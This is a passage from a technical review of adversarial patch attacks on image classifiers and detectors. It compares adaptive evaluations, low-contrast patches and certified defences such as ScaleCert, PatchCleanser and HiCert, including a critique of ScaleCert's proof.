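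How easily a defence fails also depends on the attack. Zhang, Chang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on seven earlier defences while testing their own in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026). With no defence, the object detector Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 96.2 on clean images and 37.0 under a standard patch attack. SAC, which had failed easily in the other benchmark, raised the 37.0 to 57.7. Zhang and colleagues approximated SAC's gradient by treating the whole defence as if it left the image unchanged, which may have weakened their attack.

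Zhang and colleagues also tested APE, a defence that clips large values in the network's internal feature maps. Under an attack that used gradients through the clipping step, average precision was 48.0, so APE recovered only 11 of the 59 points lost to the patch. Yu and colleagues' clipping of feature norms recovered much more accuracy in a classifier, but they designed both the defence and the attack. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had an interest in APE performing poorly, because it was a rival to their own method. They also found no official code for APE and had to rebuild it from its description.

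Most defences in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues did poorly against natural-looking patches. The researchers found little difference in high-frequency detail between these patches and others, although earlier work had blamed a lack of such detail for the failures. They suggest that defences fail because natural-looking patches differ from the ones used in training. If so, these patches could still activate first-layer filters, and a detector such as SpaNN might mainly need more varied training data. Natural-looking patches were also weaker attacks. Without a defence, they left average precision at 71 to 73, compared with 34 to 44 for three other kinds, so a defence had less lost precision to recover.

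### Hard-to-see patches against six defences

The attacks so far that beat a patch defence relied on knowledge of that defence. But Dutta and Zhang made their hard-to-see IAP patches against an undefended ResNet-50, then passed the patched images through six defences. Digital watermarking and Jujutsu locate patches with gradient-based saliency maps, Jedi uses entropy, and SAC uses a trained network. DIFFender and DiffPAD use diffusion models to find and repair the patch. The table shows how often ResNet-50 still gave the attacker's target class, "toaster", after each defence. The "Limited to 16/255" column shows results for the simpler attack, which caps the change to each pixel.

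| Defence | Brown and colleagues | *LaVAN* | Limited to 16/255 | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 0.3% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 3.8% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Digital watermarking | 1.4% | 54.0% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 53.2% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 39.8% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

SAC stopped almost all the conspicuous patches and none of the IAP patches. The gap was nearly as large for Jujutsu. An attacker can therefore evade a defence without studying it if the patch happens to lack the feature the defence detects.

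None of the six defenses uses first-layer activations. Jedi comes closest because it uses entropy, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that entropy and first-layer activations both distinguish patched images from clean ones. It was also the most effective of the six against IAP, but it stopped only about a fifth of the attacks.

These patches would probably also be hard to detect from first-layer activations. IAP starts from the original pixels and tends to alter textured areas, where the clean image may already have strong activations. The simpler attack can make only small changes to the first-layer map. However, both kinds of patch are large, and slightly altering the texture over 14% of the image might still change the number of important neurons enough for SpaNN to detect the patch. Running SpaNN on these images would show whether it does.

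### Does a patch need strong contrast?

Patches with restricted pixel values provide indirect evidence on whether an attack needs strong first-layer activations. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, Shao (2023) made universal patches using an added loss that pulled them towards plain white. Increasing the weight of this loss made the patches paler and narrowed their range of brightness. Shao optimised the patches on one ResNet-50 and tested them on a separately trained one, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The patches were 70×70 pixels, about 10% of the image.

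With its brightness range narrowed to 0.35 of the full scale, a patch succeeded 89.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for an unrestricted patch. At 0.24, the success rate fell to 74.2%. Larger patches tolerated stricter limits, which fits the idea that a smaller area needs a stronger signal.

Shao then altered the finished patches. Adding the same value to all pixels, which shifts the colour but keeps the texture, hardly changed the results. A light blur over 3×3 pixels lowered the success rate from 89.4% to 47.8% for the unrestricted patch, from 89.5% to 22.7% for the patch limited to a range of 0.35, and from 74.2% to 10.1% for the one limited to 0.24. The patches therefore depend on fine local texture, which first-layer filters detect, but this texture does not need the full range of brightness.

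The link between contrast and activation is simple for an edge filter whose weights w add up to zero. Suppose a patch has pixel values u between 0 and 1, and the attacker compresses them around middle grey to 0.5 + c(u − 0.5), with c below 1. Inside the patch, the filter's output becomes

Σ w · (0.5 + c(u − 0.5)) = c · Σ w · u,

because the constant terms cancel. A patch with 35% of the full contrast can therefore produce at most 35% of the strongest possible edge response. Filters that respond to plain colour or brightness do not have this limit, and neither does the patch's border, where a pale patch may stand out against a dark background. Shao did not measure first-layer activations, so it is unclear how visible these patches would be to a detector.

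Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an attack on their own defence, ASD. It blurs areas with strong wavelet coefficients, which measure local contrast at several scales. For one adaptive attack, they confined the patch's pixel values to a band 0.17 wide, about a sixth of the full range. The patch then had weaker coefficients than ordinary parts of an image, but average precision for Faster R-CNN with ASD still fell from 96.3 to 58.8. An unrestricted patch lowered the undefended detector's score from 96.2 to 37.0, so the restricted patch caused a drop nearly two thirds as large.

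This is good evidence that a patch can fool an ordinary object detector without unusually strong local contrast. It does not show how well such a patch would evade SpaNN or Saliuitl, which use the whole map. The attack also became considerably less effective, which partly supports the designers' claim of a trade-off between stealth and effectiveness.

The trade-off was much steeper when the victim model had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist faint perturbations. Zhang and colleagues combined ASD with a Faster R-CNN trained this way. Average precision was then 92.7 under the low-contrast patch and 88.0 under the strongest of their three adaptive attacks. Patches optimised against this model alone had stronger coefficients than ordinary image regions at every scale measured. A first-layer detector might therefore work better alongside an adversarially trained model,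 because weak patches would do little harm and effective ones would be easier to detect.

Low-contrast patches may also work less well when printed. Shao simulated printing errors by randomly changing each colour value by up to 20%. This reduced the unrestricted patch's success rate from 89.4% to 83.3%, and that of a patch restricted to a brightness range of 0.24 from 74.2% to 27.3%. In a few photographs of printed patches, the restricted ones still worked about as well as the original, but Shao reports no success rate for them.

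### Which tests included a first-layer detector?

| Test | Defences attacked | Attacks | Adapted to each defence? | Defences that use internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | Whole-image | Where needed | Three detectors, one with a first-layer stage |
| Chiang and colleagues | 2 | Patches | Yes | None |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | Whole-image | Yes | k-Winners-Take-All, which alters activations but does not detect attacks |
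| Zheng and colleagues | 11 | Patches | Yes, except the two certified defences | Z-Mask, which uses shallow and deep layers |
| Dutta and Zhang | 6 | Patches | No | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 | Patches and clothing textures | Yes | APE, which clips feature maps |

None of these tests included SpaNN, Saliuitl, Themis or ScaleCert. Byrd Victorica and colleagues' conclusion that bypassing SpaNN greatly reduces an attack's effectiveness is therefore based only on their own attack. Outside researchers have tested Themis only in the comparisons published with SpaNN and Saliuitl, which included no attack designed for Themis.

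The lack of an outside attack is not evidence of robustness, because it may only mean that nobody has seriously tried. Earlier results give reason for doubt, since outsiders evaded or seriously weakened all 25 defences in the three tests from 2017 and 2020. Those failures do not simply reflect a choice of easy targets, because Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had selected.

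That record means that the adaptive tests by SpaNN's designers deserve less weight than a failed attack by an independent group would. It doesn't give a probability that SpaNN would fail, because 23 of the 25 defences faced whole-image attacks and the more recent patch results are mixed. An independent attack would be most useful in image classification, where SpaNN's and Saliuitl's designers ran no adaptive tests.

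## Detection with a mathematical guarantee

When an adaptive attack fails, a better one may still succeed. For some images, a certificate rules this out, even against attackers who know every detail of the defence, because the proof assumes nothing about what the patch looks like.

### Covering every possible position

Suppose a defender chooses a set of masks, which are blank squares at fixed positions, so that every permitted patch fits completely inside at least one of them. Let x_M be the image x with the pixels under mask M blanked out. If M covers the patch, then

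x′_M = x_M,

because the clean and patched images differ only in pixels that the mask removes.

The detector classifies the image unmasked and once under each mask, and raises the alarm if the labels are not all the same. To certify a clean image x with true label y, the defender checks that the classifier f gives f(x_M) = y for every mask M. If it does, no patch can change the label without raising the alarm. One of the masks covers the patch, so the label under that mask is still y, whatever the patch contains. If the unmasked patched image x′ gets a wrong label, the two labels differ and the detector raises the alarm.

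Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) prove the argument in essentially this form in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. The idea comes from Minority Reports, a 2020 defence. The argument uses no activation map and works equally well for garish and faint patches.

Minority Reports is slow because it moves its mask across the image in very small steps, which requires many masks. For a patch covering 2% of a 224×224-pixel image, Han and colleagues count 36,481 runs of the classifier (191 mask positions along each axis), which take about 49 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU.

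Larger masks need fewer positions. *PatchCleanser* shows that a mask moved s pixels at a time must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to cover every patch of width p. For a 32-pixel patch and six positions per axis, s is 33 and the mask is 64 pixels wide, so 36 masks are enough. However, each mask hides about 8% of the image, and a larger mask is more likely to hide something the classifier needs, which would leave the image uncertified.

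### Masking inside the network

PatchGuard and PatchGuard++ reduce the computation by masking the final feature map instead of the pixels. Both need a network with small receptive fields, so that a patch can affect only a limited number of final positions. In PatchGuard, the patch must produce very large values at those positions to control the average, and Xiang and colleagues remove the values that look abnormal. PatchGuard then returns a label, so its certificates are for recovering the correct label.

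PatchGuard++, by Xiang and colleagues, only detects patches. It slides a mask over the feature map and raises an alarm if a masked prediction differs from the original with confidence above a threshold τ. The network computes its features once and repeats only the last step for each mask. An image can be certified only if every masked prediction is correct and has confidence above τ. Lowering τ therefore certifies more images but causes more false alarms.

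Small receptive fields make the classifier itself less accurate. Han and colleagues designed ScaleCert to avoid that cost by using an ordinary ResNet-50.

### How ScaleCert uses the first layer

ScaleCert changes the victim model before applying the masking argument. It keeps the strongest 10% to 20% of positions in the first-layer activation map and sets the rest to zero. At 20%, about 2,500 of ResNet-50's 12,544 positions remain. Han and colleagues fine-tune the network with this pruning and with randomly placed windows covered, so that it learns to classify images under both conditions.

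For each image, the detector then works as follows:

1. It traces the kept positions back to the pixels that influence them, which form a region R.
2. It covers one window at a time, but only windows that overlap R. The pruned network ignores everything outside R, so covering other windows should change nothing.
3. It raises the alarm if a block of neighbouring windows all give the same new label, or if the majority label differs from the original.

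To certify a labelled clean image, ScaleCert checks that every window overlapping R gives the true label. By the theorem, every image that passes this check has certified detection.

### The two cases of the proof

In the first case, the patch overlaps region R of the clean image and produces a wrong label. Some windows cover the patch completely. Han and colleagues state that the positions kept under such a window match those of the clean image under the same window. The classifier therefore gives the true label, which conflicts with the attacker's label and triggers the alarm.

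This step works only if ScaleCert selects the strongest positions after covering the patch. At 10%, it keeps 1,254 positions. A 32-pixel patch can affect up to 361 positions, so it could displace up to 361 of those selected on the clean image. If ScaleCert selected positions on the attacked image and reused that selection after covering the patch, as few as 893 of the clean image's selected positions would remain. The proof would then fail because the certification never tested the network on that input.

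If ScaleCert selects the positions again after each covering, the step holds because the two covered images are identical pixel for pixel and so have the same strongest positions. Han and colleagues describe the pruning as dynamic and independent for each window, which suggests that ScaleCert does this.

In the second case, the patch lies outside the clean image's region R. A window that covers it may also lie outside R, where the certification tested nothing. Covering such a window leaves all the kept positions unchanged, so the label is the same as for the uncovered clean image. The proof works only if that label is correct. The printed certification routine does not check this, but the check would be easy to add.

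Another problem is that the proof considers only unmerged windows, but ScaleCert merges heavily overlapping windows into larger ones to save time. Han and colleagues describe this step after the one that discards windows outside R. R depends on the image, so an attacker can change it. If the merged windows change with R, the window that covers the patch might be one that the certification never tested.

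Zhou and colleagues dispute ScaleCert's certificate. They list the method as having no deterministic guarantee and write that its own paper shows how its strategy could be broken, but they give no counterexample. Han and colleagues concede that their algorithm may fail on rare images that violate their assumption, but they don't name the assumption. They call their certified accuracy a lower bound, but the figure is too high if the proof fails on any of the images they counted as certified.

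The proof looks repairable if the method makes a new selection for each window and uses a fixed set of windows. It then becomes the ordinary masking argument applied to a pruned network. Checking whether the published figures meet both conditions would require reading the code.

### ScaleCert's results

Han and colleagues tested ScaleCert and PatchGuard++ on ImageNet for single square patches of five sizes. All figures are percentages.

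| Patch area | ScaleCert, clean accuracy | ScaleCert, certified accuracy | PatchGuard++, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.8 | 60.4 | 36.3 |
| 2% | 58.5 | 55.4 | 33.9 |
| 3% | 56.4 | 52.8 | 31.1 |
| 5% | 54.0 | 48.7 | 25.3 |
| 8% | 50.6 | 42.7 | 22.2 |

ScaleCert's lead over PatchGuard++ depends partly on the settings. For a 2% patch, Xiang and colleagues report 39.0% with τ = 0.5 and 45.4% with τ = 0.3, the latter at a clean accuracy of 56.1%. At a similar clean accuracy, ScaleCert leads by about 10 points rather than 21.5. The underlying networks also differ.

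Clean accuracy is the larger weakness. In the 1% setting, the pruned network classifies 75.0% of clean images correctly without the detector and 62.8% with it. The detector returns either the network's own label or an alarm, so the 12.2-point drop must come from false alarms on about one in six correctly classified images. In the 8% setting, the share is almost one in three. SpaNN has no guarantee, but its 96.7% accuracy on effective single patches implies a false alarm rate of at most about 7%.

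### Does the first layer help?

ScaleCert's certificate does not depend on activation concentration, because a covering window would remove a patch even if the activation map looked ordinary. The certified accuracy is therefore not evidence for the claim that motivated the design, that patches must activate the first layer strongly.

The pruning could still help by reducing the number of windows or by making the labels under different windows agree more often. Han and colleagues report these results for a 2% patch with 10% of positions kept:

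| Windows tested | Window width in pixels | Time per image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 77 | 219 ms | 56.6% |
| 36 | 64 | 306 ms | 55.2% |
| 64 | 58 | 508 ms | 56.0% |

This is far fewer than 36,481 runs, but the reduction seems to come almost entirely from the larger windows. The counts are 5², 6² and 8², as expected from regular grids covering the whole image. The middle row has the same number and size of masks as PatchCleanser, which does not use activation maps.

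There is little evidence that pruning makes the labels more consistent. For a 1% patch, certified accuracy rose from 56.0% to 60.4% as the share of positions kept rose from 10% to 20%. Han and colleagues report no result for a network that keeps all its positions, so their tests don't show whether pruning helps. Zhou and colleagues quote 56.3% for an adapted version of Minority Reports against a 2% patch, slightly more than ScaleCert's 55.4%. On CIFAR-10, the original Minority Reports also certified more images than ScaleCert, by 1.5 points for a patch covering 0.4% of the image and 2.8 points for one covering 2.4%.

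### Recovering the label with two masks

PatchCleanser uses masks to return the correct label instead of an alarm. It first classifies the image with a single mask at each position, and if all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds a second mask at every position in turn. If all the labels from these pairs match the first mask's label, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

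An image earns a certificate if the classifier gives the true label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations, counting a mask paired with itself. The proof in *PatchCleanser* rules out each way of returning a wrong label:

- The single masks cannot all agree on a wrong label, because one of them covers the patch and gives the true label.
- A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the true label.
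- PatchCleanser cannot fall back on a wrong majority label. The true label would then be in the minority, and the mask that covers the patch would have carried it through the second round.

PatchCleanser works with any classifier. For a patch covering 1% of the image and a version of ResNet-50, *PatchCleanser* reports 58.4% certified accuracy and 81.7% clean accuracy. ScaleCert's certified accuracy was two percentage points higher, but its guarantee covers only detection, and its clean accuracy was 19 points lower. PatchCleanser started from a better-trained network, which explains part of the difference in clean accuracy. With a vision transformer and 36 masks, PatchCleanser takes about 0.7 seconds per image.

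### Higher certified accuracy, more alarms

The basic argument cannot certify a clean image that gets a wrong label under one or more masks. Zhou and colleagues' own defence, HiCert, certifies such an image if the classifier's confidence in each of those wrong labels is below a threshold τ. This requires the detector to raise the alarm when a masked label agrees with the original label at a confidence below τ, as well as when labels disagree.

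The proof again relies on the mask that covers the patch. If the label predicted under that mask is the true one, it differs from the attacker's label, so the detector raises the alarm. If the label is wrong, its confidence is below τ, as it was on the clean image, so the detector raises the alarm even if the label matches the attacker's.

This table compares results for a 2% patch on ImageNet. The third column gives the share of clean images that a defence labels correctly without raising an alarm. The basic masking rule and HiCert use a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

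| Defence | Guarantee | Correct and no alarm | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | Recovery | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | Detection | 60.9% | 39.0% |
| ScaleCert | Detection | 58.5% | 55.4% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | Recovery | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | Recovery | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| Basic masking rule | Detection | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | Detection | 61.4% | 77.9% |
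| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | Detection | 13.7% | 82.4% |

HiCert's certified detection accuracy of 82.4% almost equals the network's undefended accuracy of 82.5%, but at that setting it raises the alarm on 83% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. At τ = 1, it would certify every image and raise the alarm on all of them. Certified detection accuracy therefore means little without the false alarm rate. For a system that receives mostly clean images, the basic rule is the better of the two, though it still raises the alarm on 16% of correctly classified clean images.

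Better training may be an easier way to certify more images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to traffic-sign photographs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of images when ResNet-50 had ordinary training, but 60.0% when the network was trained to handle masks, which lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. This suggests that certification depends heavily on how well the network tolerates missing pixels.

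### Verifying the network itself

In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) try to prove that an existing network resists patches without added masks or an alarm. Their method divides the image into small groups of pixels and lets the attacker change at most k groups, each by a total of at most ε. It then looks for the change that most favours a chosen wrong class over the true one. If that change still leaves the true class ahead, no allowed change can make the network choose that wrong class.

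Checking every choice of groups is slow, so Nakagawa and colleagues replace the choice with a single condition on the changes d_g to all the groups:

Σ_g ‖d_g‖ ≤ kε.

Every permitted attack satisfies this condition, because at most k terms are above zero and none exceeds ε. A proof for all changes that satisfy the condition therefore covers every permitted attack. The condition also allows some changes that no permitted attack could make, so the method may fail to verify some safe networks. In tests on small networks, the method took less than 3% of the time of the version that checks the choices, and its computed worst case was 0.34% higher on average.

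On a network trained to resist attacks, with two hidden layers of 20 units, the method verified 91 of 100 handwritten digits, compared with 70 for the best earlier method. But on a larger network with ordinary training, it verified 69%, while two earlier methods verified 84%.

The patches in these tests were tiny and faint. In the 91% result, the attacker could change one group of four pixels by up to 0.1 in L2 norm, whereas four pixels with freely chosen values could change by up to 2. The groups are fixed, so with k = 1 the proof does not cover a patch of the same size that crosses a boundary between groups. Nakagawa and colleagues did not test convolutional networks and leave high-resolution images to future work.

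### What a certificate leaves out

If the patch is too large for any mask to cover, some of its pixels remain visible in every test and the proof no longer applies. Preparing for larger patches lowers certified accuracy, which for PatchCleanser with a vision transformer falls from 62.1% for a 32-pixel square to 46.1% for a 64-pixel square and 20.5% for a square half as wide as the image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports certificates for between 29.9% and 57.3% of images against a 96-pixel patch, but these guarantee only that the true label stays among the network's top few predictions.

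ScaleCert's proof also assumes a single square, so it does not cover a patch split in two. Masks can cover several patches if the defender tests them in combination, but this also reduces the share of images that can be certified. On 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 63.2% against one square covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two squares of 1% each. Allowing any rectangle of up to 1%, instead of only a square, lowered the certified share from 68.2% to 49.8%.

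Images without a certificate are often vulnerable in practice. When Zhou and colleagues attacked the basic masking rule on ImageNet with real 32-pixel patches, they fooled the classifier without raising an alarm on almost all the images that the rule could not certify. ScaleCert leaves 39.6% of ImageNet test images uncertified at its best setting, but nobody has reported trying the same experiment on those images.

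An operator also cannot normally tell whether an incoming photograph is protected, because these certificates require a clean image and its true label, and a deployed system has neither. Certified accuracy on a test set only estimates how many incoming photographs are protected. *MRCert* (2026) tries to solve this problem by certifying images that may already carry a patch.

Certified detection also does not stop an attacker from triggering alarms. Anyone who can place a patch in view may be able to make the system repeatedly withhold its prediction. *PatchCleanser* cites this as a reason to prefer recovery where no person is available to take over, as in a fully self-driving car.
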